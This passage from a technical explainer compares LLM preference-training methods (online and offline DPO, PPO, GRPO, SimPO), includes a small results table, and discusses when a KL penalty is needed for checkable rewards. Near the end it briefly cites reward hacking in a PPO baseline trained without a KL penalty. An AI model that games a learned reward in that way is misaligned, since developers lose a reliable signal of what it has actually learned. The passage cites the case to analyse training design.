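If fresh responses account for much of PPO's advantage, DPO should benefit from them too. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Fully online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and both did much better than offline DPO. A semi-online version, which only periodically updates the model that generates responses, performed nearly as well as the fully online one. This result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about slight shuffling. Semi-online training also lets developers generate responses in large batches while training continues.

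Shi, Song and colleagues explain why online DPO can behave like RLHF. If pairs are sampled the right way, each step on the online DPO loss points in nearly the same direction as a step on the RLHF objective. Their analysis uses a sampler called PILAF, which draws some pairs directly from the policy. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy slightly further from the reference and one from a version slightly closer to it. The approximation gets worse as rewards grow larger or the implicit reward fits them less well. In the GPT-2 experiment, which multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF had a clear advantage at 4, as predicted.

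Online DPO loses much of DPO's appeal because it requires a judge, the reference model and a steady supply of generated text, though it still doesn't need PPO's critic.

### Recent results are closer

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares DPO, PPO, GRPO and other methods on small models, averaging scores over eight kinds of task, including mathematics and role-play.

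| Model | Before | DPO | GRPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.94 | 4.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.23 | 6.62 |

PPO scored best on one model and worst on another. On a third model, DPO, GRPO and PPO scored 7.39, 7.35 and 7.37. The differences between methods were about as small as the changes from the starting models, so the comparison does not support a general ranking. It mostly shows that none of these methods did much for small models already trained to chat.

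Corrections to DPO's loss have also brought modest gains. Yang and colleagues, who argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under certain conditions, tested a replacement loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct. It beat DPO by 0.55 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. If violating those conditions seriously harmed this kind of training, a loss designed to address the problem should have gained more on both benchmarks.

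### Checkable rewards and the KL penalty

Preference training, which included DPO for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, doesn't replace reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that training only on checkable tasks or only on open-ended ones did little to improve performance on the other kind, and sometimes reduced it. Training a model on one kind and then the other led to significant improvements.

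Some recipes leave out the KL penalty when training on tasks with checkable answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues did in their runs on mathematics, science and tool use. The main argument for the penalty is that a learned reward is accurate only near its training data. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works just as well on unfamiliar text, so there is less need to keep the policy near the reference model.

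The penalty can also keep the policy from solving hard problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the best policy solves it only about 2% of the time. At β = 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time, and without a penalty it always does. Leaving out the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

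Xu and colleagues' results fit this argument. Letting the reference follow the policy weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. This raised the share of competition problems solved from 7.5% to 9.1% when the reward came from tests, but barely changed the score on dialogue, where the reward came from a learned model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference keeps the policy too close to the SFT model on difficult tasks.

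Even when rewards can be checked, there are still reasons to penalise a model for drifting from the reference model. A checker can accept wrong answers, and even an accurate checker does nothing to preserve variety in the model's outputs or skills that the training tasks don't use.

Rewards learned from human preferences, however, become unreliable on unfamiliar text, as the reward hacking in Dai and colleagues' PPO baseline without a KL penalty illustrates. Success in mathematics without this penalty is therefore not evidence that RLHF can do without it. It is even less relevant to offline DPO, which has no KL penalty to remove. Removing the reference model from DPO's loss changes how the loss measures progress on each labelled pair, but leaves unlabelled responses as unconstrained as before.
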